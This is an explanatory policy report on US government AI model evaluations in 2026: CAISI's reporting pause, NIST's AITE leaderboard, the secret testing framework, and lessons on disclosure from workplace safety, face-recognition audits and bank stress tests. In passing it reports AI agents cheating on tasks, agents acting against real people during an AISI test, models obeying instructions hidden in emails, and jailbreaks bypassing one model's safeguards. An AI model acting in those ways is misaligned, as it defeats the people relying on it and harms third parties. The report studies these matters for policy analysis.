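On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays what seems to be the same account, so it adds little confirmation.

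The reported reason was concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pause was to last while the administration carried out an executive order signed on 2 June. The order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

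The pause may also have reflected a struggle over who would do the testing. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The newspaper described the order as a victory for Cairncross and for Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Both explanations could be true, since moving the work to security agencies would also make it more secret.

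Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers. He also valued CAISI's reports for showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for warning businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's products. He accepted that the NSA's expertise is needed but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

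Both CAISI reports that Budd cites are about DeepSeek. His letter makes a strong case for publishing results on foreign competitors but a weaker one for publishing unflattering results on American companies, a subject he doesn't discuss directly.

### What appeared after June

Three weeks after Budd's letter, CAISI's assessments were public again. The sequence in 2026 was as follows.

| Date | Event |
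|---|---|
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the directive |
| 26 June | Budd asks the administration to allow publication |
| 17 July | NIST releases CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI publish their joint assessment of Kimi K3 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |

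CAISI (2026) finished its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it just nine days later. The Kimi K3 assessment came out four days before Moonshot AI planned to make the model available for download, which gave network defenders a little warning.

In the Kimi K3 text, UK AISI and CAISI are less open about American models than CAISI was in the GLM-5.2 report. They say Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 browser flaws, while "the most cyber-capable models" managed it on 20 of the 41 on average. They don't name these models in the text. The reason may be that the evaluators had less time, as they describe the Kimi K3 results as preliminary. A change of policy seems unlikely, since the two assessments appeared six days apart.

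The third assessment covered GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and also ran their own test of the model's safeguards, which simple techniques bypassed between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

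The assessments seem to stop after 17 September. In early December, NIST listed only guidance documents after the GLM-5.3 assessment. One is a draft on measuring the extra help that AI gives people, open for comment until February 2027, and another covers preparing for incidents during training and testing. The list is good evidence that the assessments stopped, but it is not conclusive, because it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report from 2025.

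The Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), is therefore accurate about the weeks before it appeared but too broad if it refers to the whole period since June. The story also says Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. By then, two assessments had come out since the directive. Members of Congress may have missed them or been asking about American models.

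All three assessments after June were of Chinese open-weight models. Judging from the reports' dates and subjects, the simplest explanation is that the administration let CAISI continue the work that the AI Action Plan requires and held back the rest. It is hard to say what the public lost, because CAISI's earlier reports were also mainly about Chinese models. The most recent US government reports on NIST's list that focus on a single American model are the joint tests of 2024, from before CAISI took its present form.

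The GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview, which is difficult to explain if officials feared that publishing such scores would help attackers. Mythos Preview was one of the models that had reportedly caused that concern. Perhaps officials saw little danger in a bare score and worried more about detailed findings.

The administration has also been secretive about its testing rules. It finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later withheld key documents despite a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

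### A public leaderboard for volunteers

On 27 July, less than two months after the reported directive, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that will routinely publish results for named models. A different part of the agency, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs it.

Researchers or organisations give NIST a dataset that nobody else can see, along with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data in an isolated environment. Secrecy matters because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

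In its road map, NIST (2026) commits to publishing a leaderboard that lists each eligible model by name, with the data, the task, the scores and their uncertainty. The road map gives no criteria for eligibility. The programme launched with results from one model. It had three tests, and NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds.

The first three tasks on NIST's AITE platform measure usefulness, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes the platform as focused on safety. Models analyse genomic data, images from quantum research, and videos of events relevant to public safety. None of these tasks measures whether a model would help with a cyberattack or resist a jailbreak.

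Participation is voluntary, so developers that expect poor scores can decline to take part, and the leaderboard may make models look better than they typically are. The bank regulators avoided this problem in 2009 because they could require all 19 banks to participate. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page also warns that performance on the current small set of tasks may not carry over to new ones, and that a result is not an endorsement.

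AITE shows that the US government has no general objection to publishing results for named models. The programme does not yet cover tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, which are the harder cases.

### Named results from other countries

Much of the public work between governments is about evaluation methods. AISI and its partners in an international network of evaluators have tested AI agents together to improve how they measure agents, and met in Seoul in July 2026 to discuss good practice. AISI has also agreed with its Australian counterpart to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings.

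Japan has gone further by publishing a detailed report on GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. Its AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, released the report on 30 October 2026. This ability is more than twice that of the previous model, according to the 日本時事新聞 article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

By then, two governments and a rival company had published assessments of GLM-5.3 within about six weeks. None of them needed Z.ai's consent, because the model's parameters were public.

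## Accountability: who must answer for a published result

A government can publish a damning test result without making anyone answer for it. Advocates of publication often argue that it makes AI companies accountable, but accountability in the stricter sense requires more.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

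Both the obligation and the consequences can be informal. The consequences range from a fine to bad publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. Auditors, for example, usually expose waste and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. But Bovens insists that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

AISI and CAISI resemble these auditors. Neither can punish a developer, but a customer, legislator or court that reads their findings might.

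Transparency means only that people can see the information. Bovens calls open government a prerequisite for accountability but not enough on its own, because no particular forum has to examine the information released. When CAISI published the gaps it had found in GLM-5.2's safeguards, anyone could read about them, but CAISI had no power to make Z.ai explain them.

A company can also be accountable in private. Bank examiners and the EU AI Office can demand answers without telling the public what they found. Publication brings in more forums, which may want different things. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. For instance, a model's hacking ability may alarm a security agency but please an investor.

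It can also be unclear who should answer, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant leaks patient records after obeying instructions that an attacker hid in an email. The hospital, the software company that built the assistant and the developer of the underlying model can each blame the others. An evaluation result for the model itself helps because it shows how easily attackers could hijack the model before anyone built a product on it.

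### The developer and the government

A published result can give both the developer and the government something to explain.

| | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to explain | Why its model had the weakness and whether it fixed it | When it learned of the weakness and what it did |
| Who can ask | Customers, investors, regulators, courts | Legislators, courts, journalists, voters |
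| What it risks | Lost sales, fines, lawsuits | Court orders, new laws, resignations, lost elections |

Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a simple jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards. It tells the developer, which does nothing, and in June criminals use the jailbreak. If the evaluator published the finding in March, legislators can ask the developer why it left the weakness in place and ask ministers why they didn't intervene. If the finding stayed secret, the developer can say that nobody foresaw the problem, and ministers may never be asked why they didn't act.

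A published pass can embarrass a government too. When Dexia needed a rescue three months after passing the 2011 European stress test, everyone could see that the regulators had misjudged the bank. Officials therefore have a selfish reason to keep results secret, besides any good ones.

### The argument for publication

The argument that naming developers makes AI safer has four premises:

1. Someone outside the government and the company can understand the result.
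2. That audience can impose a cost on the developer.
3. The developer can change what the evaluator measured.
4. The change reduces harm.

If any of these is false, publication won't reduce harm by this route, though it may still be useful for other reasons, such as warning network defenders. For the argument to hold, publishing must also achieve more than telling the developer privately, which AISI already does. And the benefit must outweigh the drawbacks, including the risk that developers become less willing to submit their models.

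Nobody seems to have tested the whole argument on today's AI models, but researchers have studied public naming in other fields.

### Readers who can understand the result

Restaurant hygiene grades are among the easiest test results to understand. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene.

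AI results are much harder to interpret. Few hospital managers would know what GLM-5.2's score of 39.3 on a set of hacking puzzles means, or whether it matters to them.

But a result may have an effect even if most of the public doesn't understand it. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the UK put their reports on individual schools online. Bovens notes little evidence that many parents responded by moving their children or complaining, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. AI developers have a more expert audience than schools do, including corporate security teams, specialist journalists and rival companies. The first premise is therefore fairly safe, as long as the evaluator publishes enough detail for experts to use.

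Evaluators could reach more people by giving each model a single grade, but simple grades also have problems. According to Transparency Policy, a website with case studies of disclosure rules, the legal scholar Daniel Ho found that restaurant grading led to grade inflation in San Diego and that inspectors in New York scored inconsistently.

### Audiences that can impose a cost

The best evidence that publicity changes companies' behaviour comes from workplace safety. In May 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told most of its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, though a few used $45,000. The agency sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

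*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being a bad employer. A factory with $41,000 in fines is probably much like one with $39,000, but more likely to appear in the newspaper. If safety later improves more around the first factory than the second, publicity is the likely reason. Officials didn't follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points, and the analysis allows for this.

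Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, a drop of 73 percent. By comparison, earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48 percent. Serious accidents also became less common nearby. A summary by Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy adds that smaller effects reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres away.

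The published paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate in the draft was at least 40, so the result seems to depend heavily on the method of calculation.

The improvement depended on whether workers could put pressure on employers. After a press release about a neighbour, workplaces improved substantially in areas with strong unions and not at all in areas with weak ones. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from workers, who could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay.

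Customers can also react. Starbucks stopped doing business with a flavouring manufacturer a week after a press release about safety violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

The finding about unions is the most important one for AI, because it suggests that publicity works only if some audience has both a reason to object and enough power for its objection to have an effect. Workers had both, since they were the people getting hurt. Misused AI often hurts people who have no connection to the developer. For example, a company that loses its data to an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the model's developer, so it has no business to withdraw.

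Whether customers object will depend on the kind of finding:

- **Faults that hurt the customer.** A business doesn't want an agent that cheats on its tasks or obeys instructions hidden in an email. A high cheating rate in AISI's tests is a reason to consider another product.
- **Weak safeguards.** Many customers will be indifferent, and some will prefer a model that rarely refuses.
- **Dangerous capabilities.** Buyers may prize the very ability that the test flags. Mythos Preview's high score for building attacks on browsers is a recommendation to a security company looking for flaws in its own software, and to a criminal as well.

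Most of the pressure on a developer over weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities would have to come from regulators, courts, insurers or its own staff. AI researchers might play the same role as unionised workers did in Johnson's study, since skilled ones can easily find another job, but this is speculation.

OSHA's press releases were also backed by enforcement powers. They described violations of legal standards and the resulting fines, and may have made neighbouring employers think an inspection was more likely. AISI and CAISI have no such powers. The EU AI Office's powers are closer to OSHA's, so its published findings could influence other developers more.

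### Fixing what the test measured

Gender Shades, a well-known audit of face analysis software, shows that companies can fix a fault quickly after outsiders expose it. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) classified faces as male or female. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

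In August 2018, about six months after the named results came out, researchers repeated the test. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
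| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and their overall error rates had fallen. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had larger gaps than any of the named companies. This fits the idea that naming companies works, but it isn't strong proof. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. With only five companies, other differences between them could also explain the results.

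It is also hard to separate the effect of naming the companies publicly from the effect of telling them the findings beforehand. The auditors sent their findings to the three companies on 19 December 2017, about seven weeks before the first news coverage. IBM responded so quickly that the lead author presented the company's new results when the study came out. The prospect of publication may have mattered as much as publication, and an AI evaluator could get the same benefit by giving a developer a fixed period to respond before publishing.

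Independent retesting was essential. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but independent researchers measured 17.0 percent. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence.

The face analysis companies had an easy choice because the fix improved their products for customers. An AI developer is in a similar position with cheating, which AISI attributes largely to training. Hacking ability is a harder case because it overlaps with the programming skill that customers pay for, so removing it would probably make the model less useful. A developer is more likely to restrict who can use the model or train it to refuse harmful requests. With an open-weight model, the developer can fix only the next version.

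### From a better score to less harm

Leslie and Jin reported that restaurant grading also reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. The result became a standard example of disclosure protecting the public, but it is now in serious doubt.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the question in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the evidence didn't support the 20 percent reduction. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading, so cases were bound to fall afterwards. In a working paper, Ho and colleagues showed that illness fell sharply across Southern California in 1998, and that the original method produced the same "effect" in neighbouring counties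 that hadn't changed their grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline in Los Angeles was significant only when compared with central and northern California, not with the rest of Southern California. This concession largely supports their critics, because the neighbouring counties are the natural comparison for a regional outbreak. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, then asked whether grading in one county could have cut illness by a fifth across the region.

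None of this shows that grading is useless. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues say that better methods can't reliably detect even a substantial effect in so short a period. *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (Food Safety News, 2018) describes a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, who found that the city's salmonella rate fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after grading began. This is some evidence for grading, though something else in the city could have caused the decline.

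Restaurants in Los Angeles got better inspection scores, but it is still unclear whether fewer people fell ill. AI evaluators should expect the same difficulty, because serious AI-assisted attacks are rare and often hidden. It will be easier to show that publishing results improves test scores than that it prevents attacks.

A fix may also be too narrow, or cause new problems. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. When IBM tried to make its training data more diverse, it used photographs from Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

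Another problem is that if publicity makes a well-protected AI model even safer, determined attackers will just switch to one with weaker safeguards. Stronger safeguards on one model therefore do much less good while an equally capable model has weak ones, whereas a restaurant that cleans its kitchen protects its diners whatever the restaurant next door does.

The accountability argument is therefore most convincing for faults that harm a developer's own customers, such as cheating and vulnerability to hijacking. It is weakest for the dangerous capabilities of open-weight models, because buyers may want those capabilities and the developer can't recall a model once its weights are released.

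### The unpublished US testing framework

A government can also keep its testing rules secret, which makes it hard to hold the government to account. The executive order of June 2026 asked AI companies to show powerful new models to the US government before releasing them. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the voluntary framework for evaluating these models, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

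The White House discussed the framework with technology companies the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one of its provisions, an exemption for lower-cost "open" models. By September the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely been left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right was calling for publication.

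On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The group also points out that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. As the plaintiff, the group has reason to describe the framework harshly, and the administration insists that participation is voluntary.

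The government's first response came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that officials blacked out nearly everything of interest. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework itself, its legal basis, the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

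On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 60 pages it had found and that it could not release even parts of them. The Information notes that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the records.

| Record | Pages | Government's reasons for withholding |
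|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged internal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model early | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

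The government listed no record described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The only record it cited on legal authority was the draft order, which predates the framework by two months.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the 28 messages. The government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists, and a rival or a hacker could use those. The case is weaker for the framework. A description of which hacking abilities trigger a review might help an adversary, but it is hard to see how a deadline or an appeals procedure would. The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but outsiders can't check this without seeing the text. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons by early November.

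### What outsiders cannot judge

Without seeing the framework, people outside the government and the participating companies can't tell which models it covers. Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and adds that it is unclear who has access to the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AISI briefly lost access to new American models in September.

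Outsiders also cannot judge whether the government treats companies equally. Suppose two models get the same score on a hacking test, and officials ask one developer to delay its release but not the other. They might have a good reason, such as a difference in safeguards, or they might be favouring a political ally. Even if CAISI published both scores, outsiders could not tell which, because the rules for acting on a score would still be secret.

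The bank regulators of 2009 published their methods and the capital minimum, so critics could dispute the loss estimates but still see why a particular bank had to raise money. Critics would also have noticed if the regulators had spared another bank with the same figures.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the framework is voluntary. A company might agree to a delay because it shares the government's concerns, or because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. Publishing the framework's text would show what officials ask for and whether they threaten any penalty, though not what they say in private.

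So far, the lawsuit has required the government to list the documents it is withholding and defend in court its decision to withhold each one, but not to explain how it decides when a model is ready for release.

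## Credibility: when a government's findings are believed

A finding is credible if outsiders have good reason to believe it, whether or not they do. People sometimes trust careless evaluators and dismiss careful ones. Hardly anyone who reads a government's AI test results can repeat the tests, so most readers have to judge the evaluator instead.

Outsiders might trust an evaluator because it is competent, because nobody with a stake in the result controls it, because they can check its methods, or because it has published bad news before. An evaluator can be strong in one respect and weak in another. When AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people during one of its own tests, it gave outsiders more reason to trust its honesty but less to trust its precautions. Checkable methods can also make up for a lack of independence, because if a rival can rerun a test and get the same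 score, it hardly matters who ran it first.

A pass is more credible when the evaluator has a record of reporting bad results. Suppose half of all models have adequate safeguards, and an evaluator passes all of them. If it also passes 90 percent of the inadequate models, a model that passes has only about a 53 percent chance of being adequate. If it passes just 10 percent of the inadequate models, that chance rises to about 91 percent. The 2009 US bank stress test results were informative partly because ten of the 19 banks fell short.

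### Selective disclosure and silence

An evaluator can mislead readers with accurate numbers through selective disclosure, which means choosing what to release after seeing the results. Suppose two equally capable models take ten tests, and each does better on five. If the evaluator publishes only the five that the first model won, readers see that model win every time. Readers who know that the evaluator does this should ignore those wins. Those who only suspect it should give the results some weight, but less than they would give a complete set.

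Readers also have to decide what it means when a government doesn't publish a result. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that silence can reveal a lot. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller can't lie but may say nothing.

Suppose five AI developers have safeguard scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know that every developer has a score, but not what it is. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each model is average, a 60. The developers with 80 and 100 therefore gain by publishing. The remaining three average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. That leaves an average of 30, so the developer with 40 also has reason to publish. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can infer that its score is the lowest. Economists call this process unravelling,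 and it produces full disclosure without any law.

The argument fails if developers can have innocent reasons for not publishing a score. For example, five more developers might have untested models that would also average 60. Customers can't tell an untested model from one with a hidden bad score. If the developers with 20 and 40 don't publish, the seven models without published scores average about 51. The developer with 40 then looks better by not publishing, and the unravelling stops. It can also stop if publishing is expensive, a contract forbids it or customers aren't paying attention.

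### CAISI's silence about American models

The logic of unravelling might seem to imply that the government is withholding bad results when CAISI has no recent reports on American models, since a government that wanted its own companies to look strong would publish their good results.

But CAISI may have other reasons for not publishing a report on an American model. The AI Action Plan's instruction to publish covers Chinese models. According to NIST, CAISI must also assess the capabilities of American systems, but NIST mentions no instruction to publish those assessments. CAISI's voluntary agreements with American developers may restrict what it can release, and since June 2026 the administration has been moving assessments of hacking ability into a classified process. The lack of a report on an American model is therefore weak evidence, favorable or unfavorable, about that model.

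The reports include American models mainly for comparison. In the 2025 jailbreak test, their 8 percent response rate looks reassuring next to DeepSeek's 94 percent. A report on one of the American models might have examined which requests the model answered and whether the developer had since fixed the problem.

The government also made clear which conclusion it welcomed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said the 2025 findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His comment doesn't make the scores wrong, but it is a reason to give extra weight to findings that don't suit the government, such as CAISI's later conclusion that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests.

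### How CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag

CAISI's best-known claim about V4 Pro is that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI based this on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two were held out, meaning that their questions were not public. These were PortBench, which CAISI built itself, and a version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. The table shows CAISI's published scores in percent. Opus 4.6 is one of the two models that V4 Pro roughly matched, according to DeepSeek's own figures.

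| Benchmark | Field | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
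| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals a task's difficulty, and about 73 percent of the time when its ability is one unit higher. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to its combined scores. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives Opus 4.6 about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

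CAISI then plotted the scores against the models' release dates and fitted trend lines to the leading American and Chinese models. The American line was roughly eight months ahead.

CAISI gives an error range for each model's score but none for the lag. A rough calculation suggests that sampling error has little effect on the lag. If American models climbed from V4 Pro's 800 to GPT-5.5's 1,260 in eight months, they gained almost 60 points a month. The uncertainty in V4 Pro's score, 28 points either way, would then change the lag by about half a month.

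### Objections to the estimate

The choice and weighting of the tests matter much more. On average, V4 Pro scored about 16 points lower than Opus 4.6 on the first three benchmarks in the table and slightly higher on the last six. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, but hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. As a result, the three tests on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 most carry half the total weight of the nine it took. If CAISI had weighted each benchmark equally, those three would have carried a third, and the lag would probably have been shorter.

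It is also unclear why V4 Pro did worse on those three tests. It may have seen the public questions, or very similar ones, in training. That could explain its results on the two held-out tests, but it fits the hacking test less well, because CAISI based that test on challenges from an existing university platform. Alternatively, V4 Pro may be weaker at hacking, abstract reasoning and long programming tasks. The mathematics tests can't settle which explanation is right, because all the models in the table scored above 90 percent on them.

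A sceptic could also question several technical choices:

- V4 Pro attempted only some of the 285 hacking challenges, and CAISI used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set.
- The formula assumes that a model either solves a task or fails, but PortBench gives partial credit. CAISI's appendix doesn't explain how it handled this.
- A single ability number is a crude summary of a model that scores 97 percent on one test and 32 percent on another.

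CAISI's report addresses some of these doubts. The testers used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup less likely. They also controlled how much computation the models could use and the software that ran them. CAISI says it chose this form of the statistical model because it is simple and predicts results well. It also says it committed to its tests beforehand, which would have prevented it from picking tests on which V4 Pro did badly. Outsiders have to trust CAISI on this, because the report doesn't cite a dated list of the tests.

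The best outside check on the eight-month estimate is AISI's July estimate that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were four to seven months behind leading closed models at hacking. AISI measured only hacking, and did so later, so the two estimates could both be right. Together they make it fairly safe to say that V4 Pro was months behind, but eight months is an estimate for one particular mix of tests.

### Who controls CAISI

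CAISI's independence came into question in autumn 2026. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. Cairncross was also reportedly among the officials who told CAISI in June to stop publishing.

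In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. According to the story, carried by ABC News, the centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

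Critics told the news agency they feared the White House might alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the arrangement.

The story gives no example of an altered finding. But a White House that controls CAISI can mislead the public without changing any numbers, by withholding the reports it dislikes. An acting director with another full-time job is poorly placed to resist. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the scores in a published CAISI report than to assume that the published reports are a fair sample of its work.

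### Publishing the test as well as the results

An evaluator could win back some trust by letting outsiders inspect the test itself. US bank regulators have been arguing about how much to disclose. The Federal Reserve publishes the results of its annual stress tests, but for years it withheld some details of the models it uses to estimate each bank's losses in a hypothetical recession.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models in full and inviting comments on them and on the scenarios. It would publish draft scenarios by 15 October, final ones by 15 February and full documentation of the models by 15 May, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025). The Federal Reserve would respond to comments on major changes to a model before using the changed model.

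Banks had a strong reason to want this because the test helps determine how much capital each of them must hold. A flaw in a secret equation could cost a bank billions of dollars, and the bank would be unable to identify the mistake. Industry groups had sued over the secrecy in December 2024. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also objected to large yearly swings in the results and the lack of a meaningful appeals process. A Federal Reserve (2025) statement supporting the proposal adds that openness would increase confidence in the test's fairness and let the public help improve the models.

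The proposal passed by six votes to one. Barr, the dissenter, argued in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that disclosure would make the test less credible because banks would game it. Suppose the published model assumes that two kinds of loan would each lose 4 percent in a recession, but a bank knows that one kind pays more interest and would lose 8 percent. If the bank moves $10 billion from the safer loans to the riskier ones, its expected recession loss on that money doubles from $400 million to $800 million, but its test result stays the same.

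Barr also worried that banks would complain about assumptions that raised their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that were too generous, so their comments would push the test toward lower requirements. Banks might also copy the official models instead of developing their own, and then all miss the same dangers. And the Federal Reserve couldn't take back the details if disclosure proved to be a mistake. By Barr's account, the proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but didn't estimate by how much.

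In April 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters wrote to the Federal Reserve demanding that it withdraw the plan, which they compared to giving banks the "answer key" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They quoted the Federal Reserve's earlier warning, made in its defence against the lawsuit, that full disclosure could let banks improve their results without materially changing their risks.

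The lawmakers also cite as a precedent the stress test that a US housing regulator ran from 2002 on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The law required the regulator to disclose its models and scenarios fully. Both companies passed before the financial crisis, then needed a $187.5 billion rescue. The example doesn't show that disclosure alone was at fault, because the lawmakers acknowledge in a footnote that the test also relied on stale assumptions and that the companies could influence its design. Barr would reply that public review encourages both problems.

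Supporters of disclosure have an answer to the gaming objection. Randal Quarles, an earlier vice chair for supervision, argued in 2018 that examiners could watch for changes in banks' portfolios and make sure the banks held enough capital, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. This would work only if examiners spotted the changes and were willing to act.

The Federal Reserve adopted the changes on 29 September 2026, again by six votes to one with Barr opposed (Federal Reserve 2026 voting record). 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the final rules closely follow the proposals. The public will be able to comment every year on the scenarios and major model changes. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's results over two years so that the requirements change less abruptly.

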